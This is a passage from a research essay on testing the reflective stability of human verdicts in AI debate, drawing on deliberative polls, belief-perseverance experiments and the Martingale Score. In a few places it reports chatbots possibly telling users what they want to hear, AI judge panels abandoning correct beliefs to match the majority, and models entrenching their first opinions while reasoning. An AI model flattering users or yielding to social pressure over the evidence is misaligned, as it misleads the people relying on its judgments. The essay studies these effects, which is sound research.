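Rereading the transcript can also persuade judges a second time. If the council member voted for the more fluent debater in March, the same fluency may win her over again in April, and the effect will return to 10 points even though the reasons were never good. The comparison can therefore show that the effect faded because judges forgot something, but not that what they forgot was a good reason for the verdict. To learn more, researchers could give a third group a plain list of each side's arguments, written by someone who does not know which side won. If the list restores the effect as well as the transcript does, the arguments probably caused it, but if only the transcript restores it, the wording probably mattered more.

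Some control judges should read the debate for the first time at the later wave. If it moves them by 10 points while the rereaders remain at 4, the judges who read it in March now see the arguments differently. If it moves the new readers by only 4 points, the arguments themselves may have weakened, perhaps because the city has started running a night bus.

These comparisons need many judges. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researcher needs about 400 judges in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Adjusting for each judge's earlier ratings would reduce that number, and the reduction would be larger the better those ratings predict the later ones.

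## Asking again after further reading, thought and discussion

Rereading the transcript can show whether a judge had forgotten the debate, but not whether she would keep her verdict after considering material the debaters left out. To measure reflective stability, a researcher has to give judges something new to consider before asking for their verdicts again. There is no standard way to do this with debate judges. The closest precedents are deliberative polls, in which citizens read about and discuss policies for a day or more, and laboratory studies in which people think alone for a few minutes.

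### What judges read, for how long and with whom

Suppose the council member gets the traffic forecast, the draft scheme and the letter from the cleaners' union. Whoever picked those three documents has influenced her conclusion. Organizers of deliberative polls ask an advisory committee with differing views to check the briefing material for balance. This helps, but Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) point out in *DeliberationBench* that experts still have to decide what goes in, and that nobody can do that from a neutral standpoint. A researcher can still measure how much the selection matters by asking two teams to assemble balanced packs independently, then assigning judges to the packs at random. If 85% of verdicts stay the same after judges read one pack and 60% after they read the other, each figure reflects the choice of documents as well as the stability of the verdicts.

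Judges could also search for material themselves. This is closer to ordinary life, but people tend to look for support for what they already think, and each judge would read something different. Whatever the source, the researcher should note which documents existed at the time of the debate, because the debaters are not at fault if a forecast published later causes a reversal.

Reading time needs to be randomly assigned too. If judges read for as long as they like, those who spend three hours will differ from those who skim for ten minutes, and those differences, rather than the reading itself, may explain any difference in their verdicts. A short quiz on the documents shows whether judges learned anything from them.

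Discussion exposes judges to considerations that no pack contains, but it also shows them what everyone else thinks, so a judge may change her verdict because of an argument or because she is outnumbered. The researcher should record each verdict privately before and after the discussion, along with how many people in the group were on each side. The analysis should also allow for group members influencing one another, since ten groups of four usually provide less information than 40 judges working alone.

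Finally, a randomly chosen control group should only wait and then answer again at the same time as the others, because opinions can change without further reading or discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online deliberative polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, in which control groups answered the survey twice with no briefing or discussion. The controls' opinions consistently moved closer together.

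### Reporting survival at each dose

A single figure for reflective stability doesn't show how much reflection the judges did. It is more useful to report the share of original verdicts that remain unchanged after each amount and type of reflection. For example, a researcher might randomly assign 800 judges of the congestion charge debate to four groups, each with a different amount or type of reflection.

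| Dose | Judges | Kept their verdict | Survival | Extra reversals compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting only | 200 | 168 | 84% | |
| One hour of reading | 200 | 152 | 76% | 8 points |
| Three hours of reading | 200 | 144 | 72% | 12 points |
| Three hours of reading and a discussion | 200 | 142 | 71% | 13 points |

The extra reversals are the part that the reading or discussion probably caused. They may understate how many judges changed their minds, because a judge whose view has changed can still give her old verdict by a slip. Suppose every judge is equally prone to slips, before and after reflection. Let w be the reversal rate after waiting, r the rate after reflection and m the share of judges whose view really changed. Judges whose view stayed the same reverse at rate w, and those whose view changed reverse at rate 1 − w, so

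r = (1 − m)w + m(1 − w), which gives m = (r − w)/(1 − 2w).

For three hours of reading, m is 0.12/0.68, or about 18%. Converse's model assumes that some judges have firm views and the rest toss coins. Only the firm judges then have a view to change, and the model gives 12% of all judges. The simple difference of 12 points is therefore a cautious estimate.

Survival seems to level off after three hours, as it would if judges had learned most of what they could from the pack. But with 200 judges in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is about eight or nine percentage points. The table is therefore compatible with a further fall, and the researcher would need several times as many judges to rule one out.

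She could save money by taking the same 200 judges through every dose, which would also reveal judges who switch and then switch back. But judges may become more attached to a verdict each time they state it, so verdicts could appear to survive more often than they would with separate groups. As a compromise, she could follow one group through all the doses and compare its last verdicts with those of a second group that does the same reflection but answers only at the end.

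### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same survey again.

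In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up one of the largest such events. In September 2019, 523 American registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered nearly the same questionnaires at home. The researchers combined people's answers on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows how participants' average scores changed from before the weekend.

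| Issue | Right after the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Overall | −0.27 | −0.09 |

Most of the change had faded after ten months, and the rest seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. The two political parties had also moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals over the weekend, but by July 2020 people's positions had shifted much of the way back toward where they started.

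Voting was different. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Some of the gap probably existed from the start, since the control group was slightly more conservative and its share of Republicans was about five percentage points higher. But the researchers also used the control group to predict participants' votes from their earlier characteristics, including party and policy views. These predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderate or slightly liberal views.

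The policy results matter more for debate, because a judge's verdict is an opinion on a particular question. The researchers estimate that changes in policy opinions over the weekend raised the chance of a Biden vote by about two percentage points, which explains little of the voting gap.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that people's considered judgment is the one they give while the issues are fresh and they have just heard the competing arguments, so the return to earlier opinions does not count against deliberation. Later, their memories fade and they go back to their usual friends and news, which may be one-sided. If this is right, a council member who studies the charge for a weekend and reverses her verdict ten months later gave her better verdict the first time. The later verdict would still show how long the effect lasted, but it would be a poor standard for judging the first.

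### Individual changes behind a steady average

Unlike the averages above, the individual ratings in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) show how many people changed sides. In April 2009, 61 people in Idaho attended a one-day event on how the state should get its energy. They rated five options from −5 to +5 before and after the event, and the researchers interviewed 44 of them by telephone about eight months later. The researchers counted a change as substantive if the person switched between support and opposition, or moved onto or off the neutral point.

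| Option | Average before | Average right after | Substantive change at the event | Substantive change in the next eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 29% | 39% |
| Hydropower | 2.8 | 2.9 | 24% | 17% |
| Nuclear power | 1.8 | 1.1 | 21% | 13% |
| Renewables | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Conservation | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2% | 8% |

The average rating of fossil fuels hardly moved at the event, although more than a quarter of the participants changed their position. Other deliberative polls show the same pattern. Hall and colleagues cite one in Britain where 30 to 40% of participants changed sides, depending on the issue, while average attitudes shifted by only 3 to 6%.

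It is hard to tell how much of this movement the event caused, because the researchers left the groups assigned not to attend out of this analysis. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, about 25% of ratings crossed, reached or left the midpoint in a week when participants were given nothing new to consider. The Idaho figures are not clearly higher, although the two studies used different questions and scales. The switch from a written survey to a telephone interview may also have contributed to the later changes, as some people refused to give one rating for coal, oil and gas together when interviewed by phone.

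People had reasons for some of the later changes. One participant who had halved his energy costs with home improvements still argued that conservation didn't pay, and another was installing solar panels. Twenty interviewees said they had learned something at the event but kept their preferences, and 12 said what they learned had changed their minds.

The study also tested which part of the event mattered. Some participants received a 35-page briefing in advance, some joined small discussion groups, and some did both or neither. No group clearly changed more than the others. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and everyone heard an hour-long summary of the briefing and a panel of experts, so the comparison could have missed a sizable effect.

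### Measuring who changed places

Goyal and colleagues suggest another way to find changes that the average can miss. For every pair of participants, one can check whether the person who was more favorable to a proposal before the discussion is still more favorable afterwards. Leaving ties aside, Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 if everybody moves 10 points in the same direction, or if everybody moves halfway to the average, because the order stays the same.

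In the two online polls, this correlation was lower among people who deliberated than among the controls on 97% and 93% of the questions. Deliberation therefore did more than shift everyone's answers by the same amount. Goyal and colleagues think the changes in people's relative positions may mean that they reconsidered the issues. But random answers would also lower the correlation, and the control group accounts only for randomness in the answers of people who had no discussion. If an intense discussion leaves some participants unsure what they think, their answers could become more random without being better considered. Asking both groups again a week later would help to separate these explanations.

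In a third event, Goyal and colleagues matched the survey answers of 617 people in 116 groups to what they had said in discussion. Opinions moved further toward a proposal in groups where members had expressed more support for it. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions with examples or anecdotes, but no stronger where they raised new points. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a judge's verdict after discussion depends partly on who else is in the group. A researcher could estimate how much by measuring how much more verdicts differ between randomly formed groups than chance would explain.

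### Discussing the question with an AI system

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a chatbot, which costs far less than a weekend in Dallas, changes opinions in a similar way. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot behavior, and recruited 4,088 people online. Three quarters discussed one of 12 topics with one of six AI models, which were not instructed to persuade them. The rest chatted with a model about travel. The conversations on the 12 topics lasted about ten minutes on average.

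About 44% of people in the discussion group said the conversation had changed their views. The group's average shift on each proposal was positively related to the shift in the original deliberative poll, both for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such relation among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversation seems to have mattered.

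But the conversations did not narrow disagreement. On the political questions, the standard deviation of people's opinions fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls and rose by 0.11 after they talked to an AI. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that opinions did not converge than that they diverged. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and stayed about the same in the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

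Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a similar average shift does not show that people reflected in the same way. They also measured opinions only right after the conversation. In a debate study, if the assistant that helps judges reflect comes from the same family of models as the debaters, it may share their errors. A judge could then keep a verdict because the assistant repeated a debater's mistake.

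### Judges who discussed an AI debate

The deliberative polls involved no AI debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the two. People made 507 decisions on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about. The claims had correct answers. About half of the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. Every judge saw only one debate or consultancy session.

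| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same claim asked again | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, related claim asked afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

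Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant in these comparisons (p = 0.028). It may overstate the benefit of debate, because the debate judges happened to start below 50% and no group answered twice with nothing in between. If the debate judges had all been guessing, a second guess would have brought them back to about 50%, accounting for about nine of the 16 points gained. Consultancy judges started higher and did not improve, so the final gap between debate and consultancy was about nine points.

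The related claims tested whether judges had learned something general. In one topic, judges who wrongly believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy in the 1970s. The researchers then asked them whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy on these related questions was 58.4%, about the same as on the claim judges had seen debated. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over, but the evidence is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly better than chance and the true difference between the two debate conditions could be as large as 13 or 15 points in either direction. The method is still worth copying in a reflection test, because a judge can repeat an old verdict from memory but has to work out what her reasons imply to answer a related question.

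Discussion barely changed average accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The average may hide individual changes in both directions, as in Idaho. Combining verdicts without discussion worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and took a majority vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the pooled debate and discussion data, 74.0% of post-debate verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all post-debate verdicts.

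Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, which show how discussion can change a verdict for the wrong reason. They gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic in its instructions, so the majority on a panel could be right or wrong. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

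The judges who began with the true belief gave way more often than those who began with the false one.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Incorrect minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In one analysis of the identical panels that controlled for confidence, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so it would be rash to conclude that errors are more persuasive than truths. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different personas, though the reversal was clear only in panels of seven. People also may not behave like models with implanted beliefs. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a verdict is better considered after a discussion, especially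 when the participants think alike.

### Thinking alone

Letting each judge think in private instead would avoid any social pressure that discussion brings, but the evidence that a few minutes of private thought improves moral judgment is poor.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, reported encouraging results from two experiments. In the first, people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, meant to make them more reflective, before judging moral dilemmas. They became more willing to accept harm to one person to save several. In the second, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings and then a strong or weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strength of the argument made more difference to people who had time to think about it.

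Neither result has held up well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work. In one, solving the puzzles first did not make people more willing to accept harm to one person to save several. For the second experiment, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with 347 and 717 Czech students. Half the students had two minutes to reflect. The extra time did not make argument strength matter more in either replication, and argument strength itself had at most a very small effect. Two minutes is short, so these failures do not rule out a benefit from an evening's thought.

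People's first answers may also need less correction than researchers once assumed. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked people to answer each moral dilemma twice. People gave the first answer under a tight deadline while holding a complicated visual pattern in memory, which left them little capacity to reason. They could take as long as they liked over the second. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) summarizes the results: the vast majority of those whose final choice was to save more lives had made the same choice the first time. If most verdicts survive solitary thought, it may therefore be only because the judge had no new material to work with.

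De Neys also warns against assuming that the slower answer is better. He describes a study of arithmetic problems in which people who scored lower on tests of mental capacity did better than higher scorers when a simple shortcut gave the right answer. The higher scorers more often worked through every step, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

Analyzing a choice can make it worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who only tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course, and both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest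 that people who look for reasons can settle on ones that are easy to think of but unimportant, while people who rate many features may stop seeing much difference between the options.

The jam findings may not apply to a debate about a congestion charge, because a taster may like a jam for reasons she cannot put into words, whereas a council member should be able to defend her vote. Such a debate also has no panel of experts to show which verdicts got worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after analyzing reasons does not prove that the analysis did harm, and that someone might even argue that the new attitude is better informed. But they suggest that such changes can have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to analyze their reasons. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*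 (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. Paxton and colleagues reported a different effect, so researchers cannot assume that reflection shifts moral judgments in a known direction.

The researcher should record the new verdict before asking for the judge's reasons. Otherwise she cannot tell whether the reading or the request for reasons changed the verdict. If judges write out their reasons as part of the reflection, she also needs a comparison group that reads the same material without writing.

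### When to stop

The council member could always read another article. A study could sensibly have her stop when an extra hour of reading changes no more verdicts than waiting does, but that would show only that this material has no further effect. Different material might still change her verdicts.

The order of the material can matter too. Suppose the council member reads the traffic forecast first and concludes that drivers should pay for the delays they cause. When she reaches the union's letter, she treats the cleaners as an exception and supports the charge on condition that the city funds a night bus. If she had read the letter first, she might have concluded that a city should not charge people for journeys they cannot avoid. She would then have looked in the forecast for other ways to reduce traffic and opposed the charge. Either way, she has read the same pages and ends with a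 consistent set of views.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value, such as someone who knew all the facts and had thought about them for a very long time. There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. Choosing the right one already requires a judgment about what matters, but the idealized person was supposed to supply that judgment. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem as a target for AI debate, since equally reasonable ways of working through the material may lead the council member to opposite verdicts.

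One reply is that researchers can learn a good deal by trying several routes. If verdicts on a question are the same with either pack, in either order, and with or without discussion, it does not matter for that question which route was right. If they differ, the verdict depends on the route, and a developer may not want to use that question for training. Agreement is less informative when the routes have something in common. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the six AI models had such similar effects on opinions that a researcher would learn little more from conversations with three of them than from a conversation with one.

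A judge cannot unread a document, so each judge can take only one route from a fresh start, and the researcher has to compare groups of judges who took different routes. If 60% of judges support the charge after one route and 45% after another, the route decides the verdict for at least 15% of judges. Equal percentages don't show that the route has no effect. If support is 60% after both routes, 40% of judges might support the charge only after the first route and another 40% only after the second, so the route could decide the verdict for anywhere from 0% to 80% of judges. The researcher can narrow this range by separating judges according to their original verdict. If 90% of the original supporters still support the charge after each route, the route decides the verdict for at most 20% of them.

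## How to tell a considered verdict from an entrenched one

A judge may keep the same verdict after reading different packs, in any order, either because it fits the evidence or because the judge has begun to defend it. Entrenchment means keeping a verdict because one has already reached it, whatever the later evidence, and it raises reflective stability just as good judgment does. Psychologists have produced entrenchment in several kinds of experiment, which suggest how to look for it among debate judges.

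### Reading mixed evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people treat mixed evidence. They picked 48 of 151 undergraduates who had firm views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about one study that found the penalty deterred murder and another that found the opposite. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which method went with which finding. The students rated how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8.

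| Finding | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| The penalty does not deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Student supporters also reported that their views had moved 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the same evidence seemed to have driven the two groups apart.

The biased ratings have held up better than the conclusion about attitudes. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in ratings of essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarization on capital punishment, but they measured it by asking people how much their attitudes had changed, and such reports may be inaccurate. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original experiment with 118 people and found the same bias in the ratings and even more self-reported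 polarization. But when they compared people randomly assigned to different evidence, attitudes moved toward the evidence, even among those who disagreed with it. They found no backlash in any of three large experiments. A later *Errata* corrects eight details and leaves that conclusion unchanged.

Other work suggests that polarization happens but is uncommon. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish between people whose moderate views become extreme and people who start out neutral and take a side. They found that the first change does occur, but infrequently, and they suspect that thinking about the topic has more effect than the evidence itself. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 argued against participants' deeply held positions. Participants became surer of their original view only when the arguments were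 contentious and vitriolic.

Biased ratings probably come from unequal scrutiny. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. This can be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even polarization is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias.

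A council member who opposes a congestion charge would probably find more faults in a favorable traffic forecast than in an unfavorable one, but still become slightly less opposed after reading the favorable one. If her confidence in her verdict falls from 80% to 70%, the verdict stays the same, so counting reversals would miss the change. Researchers who want to detect entrenchment need to record judges' confidence as well as their verdicts.

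### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of how willing he was to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. The researchers then told some of the students that both cases were made up and that other students had read the opposite pattern. Finally, the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer on new test questions.

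The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points, from the second of two experiments.

| Group | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were false | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Students who learned that the cases were false still kept 45% of the gap. Those who had first written an explanation of the pattern kept 84%. Each group had only ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the effect of writing an explanation was statistically significant. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two earlier experiments, with 204 people in all, that found the same persistence in people's beliefs about their own abilities after false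 feedback on a task.

Anderson and colleagues think people keep a belief after its evidence is gone because their explanation for it still makes sense. Firefighting takes nerve, but it is also dangerous for impulsive people, so opposite patterns can both seem plausible. The students understood that the cases were false, but they still felt that the pattern they had seen was the true one. One warned the researchers that nobody in the other group would believe the opposite.

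Anderson and colleagues accept that an individual student might have had good reason to keep the belief, since a false case can make someone think of a real cause or remember a true example. But the researchers chose at random which pattern each student saw, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs that could not both be right. The error can therefore be seen only by comparing the groups, and the same will be true of most tests for entrenchment among debate judges.

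### Defending someone else's answer

People will also defend an opinion because they think it is theirs. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked people in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, but the tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only confirmed where each mark was, and the other half also explained why they had put it there. Everyone could correct a mark that looked wrong.

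The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, a direct replication, had 232. Participants accepted 52% of the false answers in the first and 50% in the second. The researchers asked about the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many answers had crossed to the other side of the scale after the week.

| Original answer | First experiment | Second experiment |
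|---|---|---|
| Moved, and the participant accepted it | 41% | 47% |
| Moved, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 8% |
| Left alone | 12% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect because participants were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been unsure of the true one, and unsure people change their answers more anyway. Comparing all the moved answers with those the tablet did not move is safer, because the answers to move were chosen at random. In the first experiment, about 26% of the moved answers and 12% of the others had changed sides after a week. In the second, the figures were 27% and 17%. The average shift toward the false answer was about 12 or 13 points within minutes and 5 to 7 points after a week.

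Strandberg and colleagues also report that when people had explained an answer they accepted, the shift a few minutes later was about ten points larger. This comparison has a similar weakness. People who had to explain themselves corrected more of the false answers, so those who still accepted one may already have held weaker views. Across all the moved answers, explaining had no significant effect in either experiment, and people who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not shift more. Anderson and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that giving reasons strengthens a belief, because nobody could drop out of the comparison in this way. Strandberg concludes in *The malleability of political attitudes*, after further studies near real elections, that reasoning plays an important role.

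A researcher who opens the second wave by asking a council member, "In March you opposed the charge. Why?" may therefore make that verdict firmer. If the record had wrongly shown the member supporting the charge, asking why would have made support firmer instead.

### Five probes

A researcher can look for these effects among debate judges by changing one thing for a random half of them and comparing the two halves. This shows how common entrenchment is in the group, but rarely that a particular judge is entrenched.

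One test is to have all the judges read the debate but ask only half of them for a verdict straight away. Everyone then reads a pack of material that mostly counts against the charge and gives a final verdict. Suppose 52% of the judges who gave a first verdict end up supporting the charge, compared with 42% of those who didn't. If most first verdicts were in favor, the ten-point gap suggests that stating a verdict made judges cling to it. The pack should lean one way, because with a balanced pack the effects of judges clinging to opposite sides can cancel out. Equal results would not rule out entrenchment, because a judge can make up her mind without saying so. Anderson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which beliefs outlasted the evidence for them even though nobody had asked participants to state those beliefs beforehand.

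Researchers can show some judges their earlier verdict and hide it from others. If 92% of judges who see their verdict repeat it, compared with 84% of those who don't, the display accounts for eight percentage points. Seeing the verdict may make some judges want to look consistent and remind others of a good reason for it. To separate these explanations, a third group could see a neutral summary of both sides' arguments but not their own verdict. If 92% of them also repeat their verdict, memory is the likelier explanation. Showing judges a false verdict, as Strandberg and colleagues did, would be a sharper test, but it means deceiving people about their own opinions. The researcher would have to tell them afterwards, and the firefighter experiments suggest that this might not fully undo the effect.

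**One test is to withdraw an argument** and see whether the verdict returns to what it would have been without it. Suppose the second debater cited a survey of cleaners that turns out to come from another city. One group reads the debate without the survey and rates its support for the charge at 55 out of 100. A second group reads it with the survey and gives 40. A third also reads the survey, then learns of the mistake, and gives 45. The correction restored only five of the 15 points, so two-thirds of the survey's effect remained. Without the group that never saw the survey, the researcher could not tell entrenchment from a verdict that had other support all along. An error that a debater really made is best, because the correction is then true. Asking judges to write down which argument decided their verdict would help to identify those who relied on the survey, but writing an explanation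 can itself make a belief persist, so only half should do it.

**Researchers can test a verdict by giving the judge a strong new argument for the other side.** A considered verdict may well survive, but the judge's confidence should fall, and fall more for a strong argument than for a weak one. People with no stake in the question can rate the arguments' strength in advance. Judges should also receive equally strong arguments for their own side. If those raise their confidence by eight points while opposing ones lower it by two, they are probably biased toward their verdict. Reacting similarly to strong and weak arguments is weaker evidence of entrenchment. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people generally react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, whether or not they have a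 verdict to defend. A judge whose confidence does not change may have already considered the argument, so the researcher should ask whether it was new to her.

A related question can test whether a judge still uses the reasons she gave. Carro and colleagues used one for a different purpose, to test whether judges had learned anything general from a debate. If the council member opposed the charge for the sake of the cleaners, she should also have doubts about a parking fee for night staff at the hospital. But a judge who dislikes anything that costs drivers money would give the same answer. A better question is whether the city should cancel a road-widening scheme to pay for a night bus, because a judge concerned for the cleaners would favor the bus and one biased toward drivers would favor the road.

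### Whether the direction of change is predictable

The probes require extra groups of judges, but another test uses only the probabilities that judges state before and after further reading. It relies on a property of Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in proportion to the evidence. Suppose a judge puts the probability that the charge is the better policy at 0.8. She can expect further reading to change that figure, but the average of the figures she might reach, weighted by their likelihood, should still be 0.8. For example, she might have a three in four chance of rising to 0.9 and a one in four chance of falling to 0.5. If she expected to average 0.86 after the reading, she should already be at 0.86. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

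To test for it, the researcher plots each judge's change against her starting probability and fits a line:

change = a + M × starting probability.

Suppose judges who start at 0.8 move to 0.86 on average, while those who start at 0.2 move to 0.14. The average changes are +0.06 and −0.06, so the slope is

M = (0.06 − (−0.06)) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2.

M is a slope, the covariance between the starting probability and the change, divided by the variance of the starting probability. It should be zero for Bayesian judges, because their average change should be zero at every starting point. A positive slope means judges tend to become surer of whatever they already thought, which is a sign of entrenchment, while a negative slope means they drift back toward the middle.

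Random error in the first report pushes the slope down. A judge who really believes 0.7 but happens to say 0.8 will probably give a lower figure next time, even if she has not changed her mind. If λ is the reliability of the first report, in the same sense as in Heise's formula, then

observed slope = λM − (1 − λ).

With a true slope of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.81, the observed slope is 0.162 − 0.19 = −0.03, so the researcher would miss real entrenchment. A control group that only waits helps, because its slope should be about −0.19 if its views have not changed. The difference between the groups is then 0.16, close to the true slope of 0.2. The researcher can also ask for the first probability twice in one session, use one answer to sort the judges and measure the change from the other. This works only if judges do not repeat the first answer from memory.

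A harder problem arises when all the judges consider the same question. Suppose the pack contains evidence that is twice as likely if the charge is the better policy as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a judge at 0.8 should move to 0.89 and a judge at 0.2 to 0.33. The judge at 0.2 moves further, and the slope is −0.07. Evidence of the same strength against the charge gives the same slope. Each judge could still have been unable to predict her own change, because the judge at 0.8 thought favorable evidence more likely than the judge at 0.2 did, though they cannot both have been right about the same pack.

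The researcher therefore needs many questions on which the evidence turns out about as favorable as the judges' first probabilities imply. If these are too cautious, the slope will be positive even without entrenchment. For example, a judge might say 0.7 after a short debate when the arguments justified 0.8, then correct herself after reading the documents.

### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this slope to test six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model either reasoned about a question step by step or debated it with a copy of itself. After each step, a separate model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) read the text and estimated the probability of one of the two possible answers. Two people made the same estimates for a small sample, and theirs broadly agreed with the model's (correlations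 of 0.88 and 0.72).

The questions covered forecasts of real events, opinions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. The models received no special instructions, instructions to doubt their first opinion, or instructions to argue only for it. Averaging the published scores over the six models and three kinds of instruction gives the following slopes per step.

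| | Forecasts | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Debate | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It was always higher on ChangeMyView than on forecasts for the same model and instructions. Telling a model to be critical of its first opinion made little difference on average. Each slope covers a single step, so the effect can build up over long reasoning.

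He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages fit that conclusion for forecasts and ChangeMyView, but on paper review the slopes were higher in debate. The comparison is also rough because debate turns and reasoning steps differ in length.

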